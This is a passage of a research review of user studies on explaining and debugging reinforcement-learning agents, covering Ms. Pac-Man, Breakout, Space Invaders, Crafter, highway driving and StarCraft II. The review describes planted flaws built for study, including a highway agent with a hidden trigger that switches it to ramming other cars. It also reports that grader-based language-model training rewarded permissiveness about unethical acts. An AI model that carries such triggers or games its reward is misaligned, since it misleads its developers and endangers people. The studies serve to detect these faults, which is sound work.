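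Knowing an agent's goals did not help people choose one for a job. In the study's other task, participants decided which of two agents should play for them if they wanted a high score, and which if they wanted to survive longer. Neither kind of counterfactual state made a significant difference. Gajcin and Dusparic found a similar result with their dragon game.

Huber and colleagues suggest that participants lacked knowledge of the game, not of the agents. People tend to assume that a player who lives longer will score more. The agent that avoided ghosts survived about nine times as long as the blue-ghost agent but scored less than half as much, because blue ghosts are worth so many points. A participant could therefore identify both strategies correctly and still choose the wrong agent. Short what-if rollouts would probably not correct this mistake either, since a few seconds of play are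 a poor guide to the score after thousands of steps. Telling people each agent's average score would correct it without any explanation of the policy.

### Four displays and four goals

In the COViz and GANterfactual-RL studies, participants judged which rewards or objects mattered to an agent. Towers and colleagues asked the broader question of what the agent was trying to do. They argue that next-action tests miss something important, because training rewards an agent for what it achieves over a whole game and not for any single move. They trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents, each with its own reward function, so that every question had a definite right answer:

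- **Eat dots:** 1 point for each dot.
- **Eat energy pills and ghosts:** 1 point for each energy pill and each blue ghost.
- **Survive:** half a point for every time step without losing a life.
- **Lose a life:** minus half a point for every time step alive, so that the agent does best by dying quickly.

The last goal is deliberately one that no sensible player would pursue. Towers and colleagues wanted to know whether people could recognise behaviour aimed at such a goal, because a person debugging an agent may need to.

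The study used 20 game situations, five from each of the four agents' play, with an explanation of what each agent would do in every situation. This gave 80 questions for each display. Each of the 100 participants answered four questions with each display.

Two of the displays concerned the agent's future. One was the video of a similar situation from the agent's training history, and the other was a forecast, in words and a chart, of the reward the agent expected at each of the next 40 time steps. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024) had developed the forecasts by changing the part of the agent that estimates future reward, so that it predicts the next rewards separately instead of only their total. For the robot that goes up from B1, an ordinary Q-value is 6, while a forecast would be −1, −1, −1, +9. Unlike reward decomposition, which splits the total by source, this method splits it by time.

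The other two displays concerned only the next move. One was a saliency map, and the other was a sentence that named the move.

| Display | Correct (chance 25%) | People with at least three of four right |
|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar situation in training | 53.0% | 44 |
| Reward forecast | 34.9% | 9 |
| Sentence naming the next action | 28.7% | 8 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 5 |

If all 100 people had guessed, about five would have got three or four right. Only the video led to many more than that.

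The video's lead is far too large to be luck, but the video is a recording from the training history and not a what-if rollout, because nobody changed an action or a starting state. The study also did not include an ordinary rollout, in which the finished agent plays on from the situation in question. Such a rollout would show the right policy in the right situation, so one might expect it to do at least as well as the video. Retrieval has the advantage of not needing a simulator that can save and restore states. But the result does not show that searching the training history is better than letting the agent play, or that imposing an action would improve on either.

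The video was also the only moving display. It showed Ms. Pac-Man chasing or fleeing for several seconds, while the other displays gave an image, a chart or a sentence about a single moment. The study therefore cannot separate the benefit of explaining the future from the benefit of showing behaviour. The reward forecasts also explained the future and covered the next 40 steps, but their score was modest, which suggests that showing behaviour mattered more.

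### What the wrong answers reveal

Accuracy with the videos varied widely by goal. It was 69.3% for energy pills and ghosts, about 57% for survival (inferred from the overall average), 45% for losing a life and 40.5% for eating dots. When the agent's goal was to eat dots, more people answered "energy pills and ghosts" (46) than gave the right answer (41), probably because these strategies overlap. Ms. Pac-Man cannot cross the maze without eating dots, and an agent seeking dots will also eat any energy pill on its route, so a short clip does not show which items it would have gone out of its way to eat.

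A what-if rollout ought to help people work out which goal an agent has. If the program forced Ms. Pac-Man away from an energy pill, an agent whose goal was the pill would turn back, while one whose goal was to eat dots might carry on along the new corridor. People did poorly with rollouts alone in the highway experiments, which gives some reason for doubt. But the four Ms. Pac-Man goals are distinct, so they may be easier to tell apart than the relative sizes of the three highway rewards.

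The agent trained to die was hard to recognise even on video. Participants mistook it for the agent that hunted energy pills and ghosts in 28 cases and for the agent trained to survive in 21. An agent running towards a ghost looks much the same whether its goal is to eat the ghost or be eaten, unless the clip shows the outcome. Participants may also have found it hard to believe that anyone would train an agent to lose.

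The reward forecasts showed the opposite pattern. Accuracy was 50.5% for losing a life and averaged about 30% for the other three goals. Losing a life was the only goal with negative rewards, so a participant could identify it from the minus signs without understanding anything else. The same goal could have been written as a reward for dying instead of a penalty for staying alive. The minus signs would then have disappeared, and probably most of the advantage too.

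The forecasts did contain clues to the other goals. A half-point at every step suggests survival, a frequent 1 suggests dots, and an occasional 1 suggests pills and ghosts. To use these clues, a person has to know how each goal translates into rewards. A developer who wrote the reward functions would know this, and might do far better with the forecasts than members of the public did. Researchers should therefore test forecasts with developers before rejecting them because of an average of 34.9%.

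People shown a sentence naming the agent's next action did well on one goal, survival, which they identified correctly 46.5% of the time. Much of this came from a habit of answering "survive", which they did in 144 of their 400 answers (36%). If they had given that answer equally often whatever the agent's goal, they would have got 36% of the survival questions right, so the sentence itself can have added only about 10 points. It probably could not have added much more, since any of the four agents might have a reason to go left, for example.

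Saliency maps led people to consistent mistakes. The most common answer was wrong for all four goals. For example, people most often thought that the agent trying to die was eating dots and that the agent trying to survive was hunting energy pills and ghosts. Towers and colleagues point out that a saliency map can reveal a goal only if the parts of the screen that influence the network are the ones people associate with that goal. Otherwise, a clear map will mislead people more reliably than a vague one. However, the overall score of 22.5% is not clearly below chance, so the maps may have been useless rather than harmful.

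Several features of the study probably lowered all the scores. Some participants said that the explanations or the task confused them, and there were no attention checks once the questions had begun. The agents also sometimes pursued their own goals badly, which would make any accurate display of their behaviour harder to interpret. Towers and colleagues suggest training them for longer, perhaps 200 million steps instead of 10 million. This would test the displays more cleanly, but people who debug agents often work with ones that play badly, so the results with the weaker agents may be closer to what they would experience.

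### Matching a language model's responses to an objective

Similar questions arise about language models, the programs behind chatbots. Developers often train them by reinforcement learning, using another program to grade their responses and set the rewards. Nobody writes down the grader's exact criteria, so developers may not know what they are training the model to do. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) presents a system that compares responses from successive versions of a model saved during training and proposes short descriptions of what the training rewards. In one case, where the grader was meant to reward helpfulness, the descriptions included greater length and more permissiveness about illegal or unethical acts.

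To make a description concrete, the system picks a few prompts and shows how the model's response to each one changed over the course of training. It chooses a set of examples E that maximises

F(E) = ½ × fidelity(E) + ½ × diversity(E)

Each example adds at most 1 to the fidelity score, depending on how closely its responses follow the overall trend. If the model's responses grew steadily longer overall, an example whose responses did the same adds nearly 1. For diversity, the system sorts the prompts into topics, takes the square root of the number of examples from each topic, and adds the results. Four examples on one topic contribute √4 = 2, while four on different topics contribute 4. The formula therefore discourages near-copies, as HIGHLIGHTS-DIV does.

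Twenty people took part in the test. In each question they saw four examples, chosen either by the formula or at random, and picked which of four descriptions best fitted the change in the responses. One description was correct, and another language model had written the other three. Participants were right 39.9% of the time with the selected examples and 25.5% with the random ones; chance was 25%. There were 200 answers for each kind of example. The significance test against chance (p < 0.001) treats those answers as independent, but they came from only 20 people, so the p-value overstates the strength of the evidence.

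These were recordings of real responses at different stages of training, with no imposed action or simulated alternative. In that respect they are more like the Ms. Pac-Man training videos than like COViz. The result also fits the experiments on strategy summaries, where the choice of clips greatly affected what people learned.

But the wrong descriptions may have exaggerated the difference, because the language model generated them from the same examples that participants saw. When the four examples were random, it could describe whatever trend they happened to show, while the correct description referred to a trend that might be barely visible in them. Participants who read the random examples carefully could have had good reason to choose a wrong answer.

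The correct answer was the description that the system had used to select the examples, so a right answer shows only that the examples conveyed the description. To check whether the descriptions captured what the training rewarded, Chen and colleagues trained new models to satisfy the descriptions instead of the original grader. In their main experiments, those models earned more than 90% of the reward that the original grader gave to models trained directly on it.

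## Experiments on spotting and diagnosing flawed agents

People can identify an agent's goal correctly and still miss a serious flaw in how it pursues that goal. For example, an agent may earn a high score by relying on a cue that will not always be there, and its ordinary behaviour does not reveal the flaw until the cue disappears. In most of the experiments below, the researchers planted a fault so they could check whether people found it. Saliency maps and altered images both helped people find faults. A display of alternative actions was no better than a simpler explanation at teaching people how a car could have avoided a crash.

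### Hint pixels in Breakout

In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, the researchers built an agent that plays Breakout well for the wrong reason. They took a strong "expert" agent and added a few pixels to the top of the screen that encoded the expert's most probable next move. They then trained two new agents to copy the expert. The "overfit" agent could read the move from these hint pixels. The "control" agent saw random values there, so it had to learn from the ball, the paddle and the bricks. Both agents scored at least as well as people, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching them play.

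To make a saliency map, the program blurs a small patch of the screen and measures how much the network's output changes:

S = ½ × Σ (u − u′)²

Here u is the network's score for an action on the original screen, u′ is its score for the same action on the blurred screen, and the sum is over all actions. Suppose three actions score 4, 1 and 1. If blurring the hint pixels changes the scores to 2, 2 and 2, the saliency there is ½ × (4 + 1 + 1) = 3. If blurring the ball changes them to 4, 1 and 0, the saliency there is 0.5, so the hint pixels will look much brighter on the map.

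Thirty-one students watched a video of each agent and answered multiple-choice questions. They then watched the same videos with saliency maps and answered again. Greydanus (2017), who led the research, says the students were studying engineering and had little or no experience of deep reinforcement learning.

| Which agent has the more robust strategy? | Video only | Video with saliency maps |
|---|---|---|
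| Control agent (correct) | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| Overfit agent | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

The number of correct answers rose from 11 to 18. Of the 26 people who chose an agent after seeing the maps, 18 were right. Random guessing would do at least that well about 4% of the time, so this is moderate evidence from a small sample.

The students' answers about what each agent looked at are more convincing. After the plain video, 67.7% thought the overfit agent mainly used the ball, but after the maps, the same share said it mainly used the hint pixels. Everyone saw the plain videos first, so some might have noticed the pixels on a second viewing even without the maps, but this seems unlikely to explain such a large change.

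Twenty-one people named the hint pixels but only 18 chose the control agent, so at least three saw what the overfit agent relied on and still did not judge the control agent more robust. Perhaps they saw nothing wrong with following hints that were always correct. The map shows what influences an agent, but the viewer has to realise that the influence is a problem.

The planted flaw also suited saliency maps unusually well. The hint pixels were separate from the rest of the game and had only one use, so a bright patch over them was easy to interpret. Atrey and colleagues showed that a bright patch over the tunnel in Breakout was much more ambiguous.

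The researchers also used the maps on agents with faults that nobody had planted. In the maps, several half-trained Ms. Pac-Man agents hardly responded to the ghosts, so the researchers checked the reward function and found that the agents lost no points when a ghost caught them. However, a developer who watched the agents run into ghosts might well have checked the rewards even without the maps.

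A what-if rollout could confirm a suspicion that an agent relies on the hint pixels. If the rollout started from a screen with false hints, the overfit agent should follow them and miss the ball, while the control agent should play normally. But someone would first have to suspect the pixels, and the saliency map can lead them to do so.

### A Space Invaders agent that cannot see its ship

Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, asked people to pick out a flawed agent and say what was wrong with it. The agents played Space Invaders, in which the player moves a green ship along the bottom of the screen, shelters behind barriers and shoots at approaching aliens. The normal agent saw the whole screen, but the flawed agent never saw the ship because the researchers masked that part of the screen.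 After 160 million training steps, against 50 million for the normal agent, the flawed agent's average score was almost the same.

Finding a flaw that people could not spot by watching took several attempts. An agent that could see only half of the screen played only in that half, and one that could not see bullets spent most of the game hiding under the barriers. Removing the barriers from the agent's view made no difference in the end, because the agent learned where they were.

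The explanations were counterfactual states in the form of altered screens. The agent's own network first condenses a screen into 256 numbers and then turns those numbers into a probability for each action. Olson and colleagues added further networks, which produce an altered screen in four steps:

1. An encoder condenses the screen into 16 numbers. During training, it incurs a penalty if another network can work out the agent's action probabilities from them, so it learns to leave out whatever affects the agent's choice.
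2. A generator learns to rebuild the screen from the 16 numbers and the action probabilities. It has to use the probabilities to fill in whatever the encoder left out.
3. To show when the agent would choose a different action a′, the program looks for a small change to the agent's internal summary of the screen that makes a′ likely.
4. The generator redraws the screen from the original 16 numbers and the new action probabilities.

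In step 3, the program works with a compressed version of the 256 numbers, w, and minimises

‖w − w₀‖² + log(1 − p(a′))

The first term is the squared distance between w and w₀, the compressed summary of the real screen. The second term falls as the probability of a′ rises. Raising p(a′) from 5% to 90% lowers the second term by about 2.25, so the change is worthwhile only if it increases the squared distance by less than that.

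This procedure can reveal the flaw because the ship's position doesn't affect the flawed agent's actions. The encoder can therefore keep the position among its 16 numbers, and the generator can leave the ship in place when the action changes. The ship stayed where it was in all the altered screens for the flawed agent, but it could move in those for the normal agent, for example to a place under a barrier.

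The final step does not check that the agent would choose a′ if it saw the new screen. Huber and colleagues tested this older method in Pac-Man, where most of its images failed to produce the intended action. Gajcin (2025), in *Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, left the method out of a comparison partly because such images can mislead. If the Space Invaders images were equally unreliable, many were labelled with the wrong action. Participants could still have found the flaw, because they only had to notice which objects changed.

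### Generated screens and retrieved screens

The 60 participants were not experts in machine learning. They played the game for five minutes and watched a full game by each agent. They then said which agent had a malfunction and which objects it could not see: the aliens, the bullets, the ship or the barriers.

Next, participants examined 20 screenshots in random order, ten from each agent, without knowing which agent each came from. Each screenshot appeared beside an altered version and a copy of the original with the differences highlighted. Participants ticked the objects they thought the agent paid attention to. Afterwards, the software revealed which screenshots belonged to which agent and showed each participant a chart of their own ticks. Participants then answered the original two questions again.

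Half of the participants saw altered screens from the generator. The other half saw real screens from 25 million recorded steps of play. The program chose the screen with the most similar internal summary among those where the agent had chosen a different action.

| Answer | Generated screens: before | Generated screens: after | Retrieved screens: before | Retrieved screens: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
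| Picked the flawed agent | 57% | 90% | 63% | 47% |
| Picked the normal agent | 33% | 7% | 30% | 30% |
| Can't tell | 10% | 3% | 7% | 23% |
| Named the flaw correctly | 0% | 60% | 0% | 17% |

A person who guessed both the agent and the object would be right 12.5% of the time, so about seven of the 60 participants should have named the flaw by chance after watching the videos, but none did. Participants seem to have ruled out the ship, perhaps because they could not imagine playing well without knowing where they were. Participants in the tank experiment made a similar mistake by assuming the agent would play as they would.

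The rise from 57% to 90% may not be due entirely to the generated screens, because everyone saw the video first and the explanations second. By the second round, people had spent another 10 to 15 minutes studying the agents, knew what the questions would be and had a chart of their own observations. People who saw retrieved screens had the same advantages and did not improve. The difference between the groups at the end is therefore better evidence than the rise within one group. That difference was 43 percentage points both for picking the flawed agent and for naming the flaw, about four standard errors in each case.

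The retrieved screens may have confused people, in which case this comparison exaggerates the benefit of the generated ones. Olson and colleagues conclude that giving no explanation is better than giving a bad one, but the fall from 63% to 47% could be due to chance (p = 0.14). They also state that both kinds of screen significantly improved identification, which does not match their own counts. A third group that studied the same screenshots without altered versions would have shown how much people gain from time and practice alone.

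The researchers also doubled the penalty in step 1 for the flawed agent so that its altered screens would change visibly. This was reasonable, but it meant that the two agents' images came from different settings. Some participants may have noticed a difference in how the images looked as well as in what they showed.

The retrieved screens failed mainly because they differed too much from the originals. Often, many aliens had appeared or vanished, or the game had restarted. The ship had often moved too, even for the agent that could not see it, which hid the flaw. The generated screens were less realistic (30 other people rated them 4.0 on average on a 6-point scale, against 5.0 for real screens), but they changed fewer things at once. For finding this flaw, an imperfect image close to the original was more useful than a real one that differed more, although in *RACCER*, Gajcin and Dusparic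 criticised counterfactual states that the agent could never reach.

Retrieval worked much better in the Ms. Pac-Man experiment by Towers and colleagues, but its participants watched several seconds of behaviour and did not need to compare two screens object by object. A recording of similar play would have helped much less in Space Invaders, because the flawed agent's play looked normal.

A what-if rollout in which the program forced the ship a few steps to one side might reveal that the ship is missing from the flawed agent's input. The normal agent could correct for the move, while the flawed agent might continue as if the ship had not moved. Olson and colleagues did not test this.

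### The kitchen the agent expected

Singh and colleagues showed participants an agent that had failed and asked them to work out why. The agent was supposed to make coffee in a modified version of the game Crafter, but the researchers had changed its surroundings. They invented recipes with ingredients such as lava so that participants could not rely on what they knew about coffee.

The agent used DreamerV3, which learns a world model and trains its policy on the futures this model predicts. Singh and colleagues added a reverse world model, which predicts the previous state from the current state and the action that led to it. They trained it on the same experience as the ordinary world model, but in reverse order and without the rewards.

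Suppose the agent walks past the stove when the user wanted it to use the stove. The program produces an explanation in three steps:

1. The ordinary world model predicts the state that would have followed if the agent had used the stove.
2. The reverse world model takes this predicted state and the action "use the stove", and predicts what the world looked like just before.
3. The program shows this earlier state next to the real one.

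The program predicts a future as an intermediate step but shows the participant only an expected past. If the image shows a table beside the stove but the real kitchen has no table, the participant can infer that the missing table confused the agent.

All participants saw the failure on video and in four snapshots, one from when the agent left the best route and three from random moments. The treatment group also saw the expected states, while the control group got no explanation. A random guess at the combination of object and verb phrase would be right one time in 16.

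| What the researchers changed | Correct without expected states | Correct with expected states |
|---|---|---|
| Removed an object that the recipe did not need | 3% | 27% |
| Moved an object that the recipe needed | 33% | 86% |
| Obstructed an object that the recipe needed | 27% | 62% |
| Removed an object that the recipe needed | 42% | 84% |
| All four scenarios | 26.5% | 64.9% |

The difference was significant in every scenario (largest p = 0.006). Each person answered once per scenario, so this result does not depend on treating several answers from one person as independent. The treatment group took no longer than the control group, at about three and a half minutes per scenario, and gave higher trust ratings.

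People had the most trouble when the missing object was not part of the recipe. Only one of the 33 people in the control group got this right, probably because most assumed that an irrelevant object could not matter. But an agent that depends on an irrelevant object has the kind of hidden flaw that a developer would want to find. The expected states helped here too, although nearly three-quarters of the treatment group still got it wrong.

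The researchers deliberately overfitted the agents to kitchens where nothing ever moved, so that small changes would make them fail. They argue that any agent will eventually meet conditions it cannot handle. That seems a fair reason to study failures, but the overfitting probably also made the explanations clearer. The reverse world model had learned from a kitchen that never changed, so it would tend to fill in the familiar layout. For an agent trained in thousands of different kitchens, there might be no single layout to show.

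It is unclear how much the participants needed the reverse world model, because a photograph of the kitchen as it was during training might have revealed the same differences, and the control group did not see one. The experiment shows that people diagnose a failure far better when they know what the agent expected, but they may not need a learned model to find that out.

### Actions that would have prevented a crash

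In *ACTER*, Gajcin and Dusparic (2024) studied explanations that change the agent's actions instead of its surroundings. Their agent crashed in 247 of 1,000 runs on a simulated highway. For each crash, ACTER searches for a sequence similar to the agent's last five actions that would have avoided it.

First, a new sequence has to prevent the crash when the other cars behave exactly as they did before, which makes this test a strict counterfactual query. The program then reruns the sequence with different traffic to see how often it still prevents a crash. It also prefers sequences that change few actions and make those changes shortly before the crash.

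These aims can conflict. Suppose the original actions were "faster, idle, idle, faster, idle". Replacing the second "faster" with "slower" changes one action and might prevent the crash in 60% of traffic conditions, while slowing down twice changes two actions but might prevent it in 90%. Neither option is better in every respect, so ACTER keeps both. It searches with an evolutionary algorithm, which starts with slightly altered copies of the original sequence, combines and mutates them, and keeps the best.

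The search worked well by its own measures. ACTER found solutions for 89% of the crashes, while five simpler methods that changed only one action found solutions for 15% to 53%. On average, ACTER's solutions worked in 85% of the simulated traffic conditions, compared with 61% to 76% for the simpler methods.

ACTER fixes all five actions in these sequences in advance, so they are not quite what-if rollouts, in which the agent's policy takes over after the changed action. They show how someone could have avoided the crash, but not what the agent would have done after a different move.

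The user study split 60 participants into two equal groups, and each person studied ten crashes. One group learned which earlier action to change and what the car should have done instead, while the other learned only which action to change. Everyone then saw new crashes without explanations, each with only one correct solution, and had to say which action to change and how. The researchers dropped one of the ten test questions because of a display error.

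| Explanation during training | Identified the action to change | Corrected the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Which action to change, and what to do instead | 42.6% | 17.0% |
| Which action to change | 42.2% | 18.5% |

Neither difference was significant. The first question gave little reason to expect one, because both groups had learned during training which actions to change. The second question was the better test of ACTER's additional information, and people who had that information did no better. With 30 people per group, the study could have missed a benefit of 5 to 11 percentage points, depending on how strongly each person's answers were correlated, but it is very unlikely to have missed one as large as those in the Space Invaders or coffee experiments.

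Every participant saw an explanation, so the study does not show whether either kind was better than none. If participants picked one of the last five actions, guessing would be right 20% of the time, so their 42% accuracy suggests they knew something. But they might have known it from ordinary experience of traffic.

Participants rated ACTER's explanations as significantly more useful, detailed and actionable than the simpler ones, and reported more confidence in their understanding. They apparently valued the extra information even though they could not apply it to new crashes.

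### Why the crashes were harder to diagnose

Gajcin and Dusparic suspect the task was too complex for non-experts. Earlier studies of counterfactual states had shown participants one state at a time, whereas participants in this study had to follow a chain of states and actions. They suggest that people who know reinforcement learning might do better.

The crashes also had no known common cause. In Space Invaders, by contrast, every screenshot of the flawed agent gave participants another chance to notice that the ship never moved, and the software added up their observations. On the highway, slowing down might prevent one crash but cause another if a car was close behind. The solutions to the ten crashes may therefore have had no simple rule in common that participants could apply to the next crash.

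Participants in the coffee experiment saw an explanation of the same failure they had to diagnose, so they did not need to apply what they had learned from one failure to another. The ACTER study rightly withheld explanations of the test crashes, since participants could have copied the answers from them, but this made its test much stricter than the coffee experiment.

The experiments also differed in the answers they required. People can see in a still image that an object is missing or has not moved, but to say when a car should have braked, they have to judge speeds and distances over several seconds. Participants in the more successful experiments could also choose the cause from a short list, while the experts who inspected search trees for Lam and colleagues had no such list.

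These differences are too large for the results to show that altered states are better explanations than alternative actions. A fairer comparison would use the same flaw and the same questions for both displays.

Grading people's answers by trying them out would also help. *ReplayRCA* (2026) describes this approach for language models that diagnose other language-model agents' failures. The program restores the world to an earlier point, inserts a corrected action and lets the agent continue. The diagnosis counts as right if the agent then succeeds. Since the agent might succeed on a second attempt anyway, the test includes a placebo comparison. With such a test, researchers could include crashes that have more than one solution. Many highway crashes might not happen again in different traffic, so the placebo comparison would be essential for them.

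### Searching for a hidden trigger

*Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* describes a study in which researchers gave a highway agent one consistent fault. The car drives normally until it is in the second lane and above another car on the screen, then switches to a policy that tries to hit other vehicles. Participants have to find the event that triggers the change.

Users can search recordings of an agent with a tool called ASQ-IT. They use menus to choose conditions for the start and end of a clip, such as "starts in lane 1 behind a car" and "ends in lane 4". The tool translates these choices into a logical formula and finds clips that satisfy it.

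In a usability test, people without training in logic learned to do this in about ten minutes. After two exclusions, 38 participants matched searches with clips or descriptions, choosing from four options each time. They beat chance on all six questions and scored about 90% on four of them. Most errors came from confusing "behind" with "in front of", or from ignoring a condition on what happened in the middle of the clip.

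For the fault-finding task, the researchers recruited 13 graduate students who had taken a course in AI or machine learning. Eight used ASQ-IT and five watched up to 40 clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. These groups are too small to compare accuracy reliably, but the researchers also asked participants to think aloud while they worked.

One participant first had to identify which of four possible triggers made an agent switch to favouring the top lane. Eight clips of the first trigger showed nothing unusual. The participant then asked for clips that ended in the top lane, hoping to challenge the agent and perhaps see it crash. The researcher had to explain that the tool only retrieves clips in which the requested events happened, so it could not show the agent failing to carry out a request. The participant later chose the third trigger, after seeing the car move to the top lane in all 12 clips.

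The participant was trying to use a library of recordings to run an experiment on the agent. People in the usability test similarly wanted to see how the car would react to obstacles, merging lanes and other cars that suddenly braked. A search can't find a situation that was never recorded. A what-if rollout could start from one, but none of these experiments gave people that option.

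## Case studies of people inspecting an agent's predicted futures in StarCraft II

If an agent plans with a search tree, a person with a "what if?" question can look up the agent's own prediction, even for an action it did not take. Researchers at Oregon State University explored this with the game Tug of War, after Anderson and colleagues had mixed results with saliency maps and reward bars in the tank game. The studies show that people can find errors in a search tree, but provide much less evidence about how much seeing the tree improves people's understanding of the agent.

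### Tug of War and its agent

Tug of War runs on the StarCraft II game engine. The map has a top lane and a bottom lane, and each player has a base at one end of every lane. A new wave begins every 30 seconds. Just before each wave, both players choose a lane and spend minerals, the game's currency, on buildings there. Each building then produces one unit per wave, which marches down the lane and attacks whatever it meets. Players cannot steer the units. Marines beat immortals, immortals beat banelings, and banelings beat marines. A player wins by destroying either enemy base. If 40 waves pass first, the player whose base has the lowest health loses.

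Chance affects the fights slightly, but the opponent's plans are a larger unknown. *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions* (2020) gives the example of an opponent who is saving minerals for a purpose the player can only guess.

The agent works with a summary of the game: the health of the bases, the number of each kind of building, and how many units of each kind stand in each quarter of a lane. It chooses a purchase in four steps:

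1. An action ranker, a network that scores possible purchases, keeps the agent's 20 most promising options and the enemy's 10.
2. A transition model, which is the agent's world model, predicts the state 30 seconds later for each of the 200 combinations.
3. The agent repeats the process from every predicted state with 5 of its own options and 3 of the enemy's. This gives up to 3,000 states one minute ahead.
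4. A value function estimates the probability of winning from each of those states, and the agent picks the purchase with the best worst case.

In symbols, the value of a purchase a is

value(a) = min over e, max over a′, min over e′ of V(s″)

Here e is the enemy's purchase, a′ and e′ are the purchases one wave later, and V(s″) is the estimated probability of winning from the resulting state. The formula treats the enemy as if it could see and reply to the agent's purchase, although in the game both players choose at the same time.

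One wrong prediction can change the agent's choice. Suppose it looks only one wave ahead and compares two purchases (the numbers are invented):

| Agent buys | Chance of winning if the enemy builds in the top lane | Chance of winning if the enemy builds in the bottom lane | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marine building | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| Immortal building | 75% | 70% | 70% |

The agent should buy the immortal building. But if the transition model wrongly predicts that the agent's damaged bottom base will recover, the 60% might become 80%. The marine building would then have the better worst case, and the agent would buy it. An error that raised the 90% to 95% would not change the agent's choice.

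### Reading one decision

Lam and colleagues built an interface that shows these trees alongside a replay of the game. The user pauses at a decision, sees a chart of the estimated chance of winning for each of the 20 purchases, and opens the tree. At first the tree shows only the line of play the agent rates best for both sides.

At decision 20 of one game, a miniature map on the left shows the current state. The display next shows the agent's preferred purchase, one marine building and one immortal building in the top lane, and the enemy purchase it expects, five marine buildings in the same lane. A predicted map for decision 21 follows, then another pair of purchases and a predicted map for decision 22. The agent estimates that it has an 88.8% chance of winning by destroying the enemy's top base. The user can also open the agent's fourth-best purchase and follow it to a different map at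 decision 22, where the estimate is 84.0%.

The second line shows the predicted result of a counterfactual action, but it is not a what-if rollout, because the search picks the later moves for both sides and the transition model predicts their consequences without running the game. The model also predicts only one outcome for each pair of purchases, so the user cannot see how much the result might vary by chance.

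### Predictions that break the rules

Three software developers who had built this interface and two designers of the agent were the first to use it to look for flaws. They worked together for about four hours on 13 games that the agent had lost. They soon stopped examining early decisions, where nearly all purchases had the same estimated chance of winning. They concentrated on moments just before the estimate dropped sharply, and on decisions where it varied a lot between purchases.

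They found several kinds of impossible prediction:

- At decision 39 of one game, the agent expected its bottom base to be almost destroyed, but expected the base to have more health at decision 40. Bases cannot regain health.
- The agent expected the enemy to have two immortals, although the enemy had no building that could produce them.
- In two predicted futures, neither player bought anything in the bottom lane, yet the number of marines there differed. Purchases in one lane cannot affect the other.
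- The agent expected its base to fall to about zero health, which would end the game, but then predicted another wave and gave itself some chance of winning.

The team also found two almost identical lines of play with very different evaluations. In one, the agent expected to destroy the enemy's top base, and in the other, the bottom base. The difference in evaluations breaks no rule, but it suggests that the value function is unreliable.

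Lam and colleagues argue that such errors must come from the learned networks, because the search would choose perfectly if the networks were perfect. That is mostly right, but the last impossible prediction may be an exception because, as they acknowledge, the tree-building program could have treated a base with almost no health as destroyed and stopped there.

An exact simulator could not have revealed the false predictions about health and units, because it enforces the game's rules. In a rollout from decision 39, the base would stay damaged, and a viewer would see the results of a bad purchase but not the false expectation that may have led to it. Likewise, agents such as AlphaZero, which plays chess, Go and shogi, plan with exact rules, so their search trees cannot contain impossible positions, although they can still misjudge possible ones.

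A simulator would still help find other errors. The team recognised these predictions as wrong because the rules forbid them. But if the agent predicted that three marines would survive a fight and none did, nobody could tell from the tree alone. Running the game several times from the same state and comparing the results with the prediction would expose such a mistake.

The case study shows that experts can find real flaws in a search tree, which was uncertain beforehand because the trees are so large. It does not show how much the interface helped, because no second team looked for flaws without the tree and these five people knew the system better than almost any other user would. They also did not test whether the errors caused the losses. They could have done so by correcting a false prediction, rerunning the search and checking whether the agent chose differently.

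### Counting the impossible predictions

Most of the flaws were simple enough to describe that a program could search for more instances. The team wrote a script to search six lost games for predictions that a base would regain health. In four of the games, the agent had made this mistake shortly before losing, sometimes predicting a gain of more than 10%.

In *Beyond Value*, Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues (2022) developed this idea into a tool. The user writes a rule that predictions should obey, and the tool highlights every prediction in the agent's trees that violates it. The agent won 80% to 90% of its games against opponents that did not plan. The developers examined one game that it lost, which contained 29 decisions and 103,520 predicted transitions between states.

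| Impossible prediction | Times found | Where in the game |
|---|---|---|
| The enemy's top base regains health | 26,540 | All but the first two decisions, or nearly all |
| A base loses health before the opponent has any buildings | 6,311 | First five decisions |
| The agent's own top base regains health | 2,403 | Five decisions |
| An immortal exists without a building to produce it | 663 | Three decisions, mostly the last |

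About a quarter of the predicted transitions broke the rule about the enemy's top base. If that rate is typical, the agent usually wins despite these errors. A small rise in a base's health may barely affect the estimated chance of winning, and the search ignores errors in futures that do not determine the worst case. A developer who finds an impossible prediction in a lost game has therefore found a fault in the model, but not necessarily the reason for the loss. Neither study reports how often the same errors occur in games the agent wins, which would help developers judge whether the errors contribute to losses.

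Seven graduate students who had taken a course in reinforcement learning then tried the tool. After a 30-minute tutorial, they spent the rest of a two-hour session writing rules. Of their 126 rules, 98 followed from the rules of the game, 12 described things that would usually hold, and 16 rested on mistaken assumptions. Most of the valid rules were the students' own ideas, not variations on the tutorial's examples. Many concerned cases where the agent predicted a win or loss when it should not have, such as predicting some chance of winning in a lane where its base had no health left.

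These counts measure how well the students could write tests, not how many distinct faults they found. A mistaken rule can also make a correct prediction look like a fault, so users need to know the game well. The method works only if the agent plans with quantities that people can read, such as base health. MuZero, a later program related to AlphaZero, plans with internal codes that have no agreed meaning, so a user could not state the rule about base health.

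### How experienced players search a replay

In *Toward Foraging for Understanding of StarCraft Agents*, Penney, Dodge and colleagues (2017) studied how people look for evidence when, unlike the developers, they do not know which moments to examine. They recruited ten pairs of students who had played StarCraft II but did not study computer science. Each pair watched a replay of an ordinary 16-minute game, which they could pause, rewind and explore, and wrote down the decisions that mattered most to the outcome.

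The participants believed that one player was an AI with some flaws, but both were human professionals. They saw no predicted futures or explanations. The study is therefore evidence about how people search a complicated record of play, not about how well they understand an agent.

Of the 202 questions participants asked each other, 148 (73%) were about what was happening or had happened. Only 21 were about why a player had or hadn't done something, and 16 were about what a player could have done or would do next. Two talkative pairs asked most of the questions, but the other eight pairs asked the same share of "what" questions. This suggests that viewers need to follow the present state of a game before they can make much use of its possible futures. Penney and colleagues point out that participants may have avoided questions their partner could not answer, so the counts don't show that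 people have little use for what-if displays.

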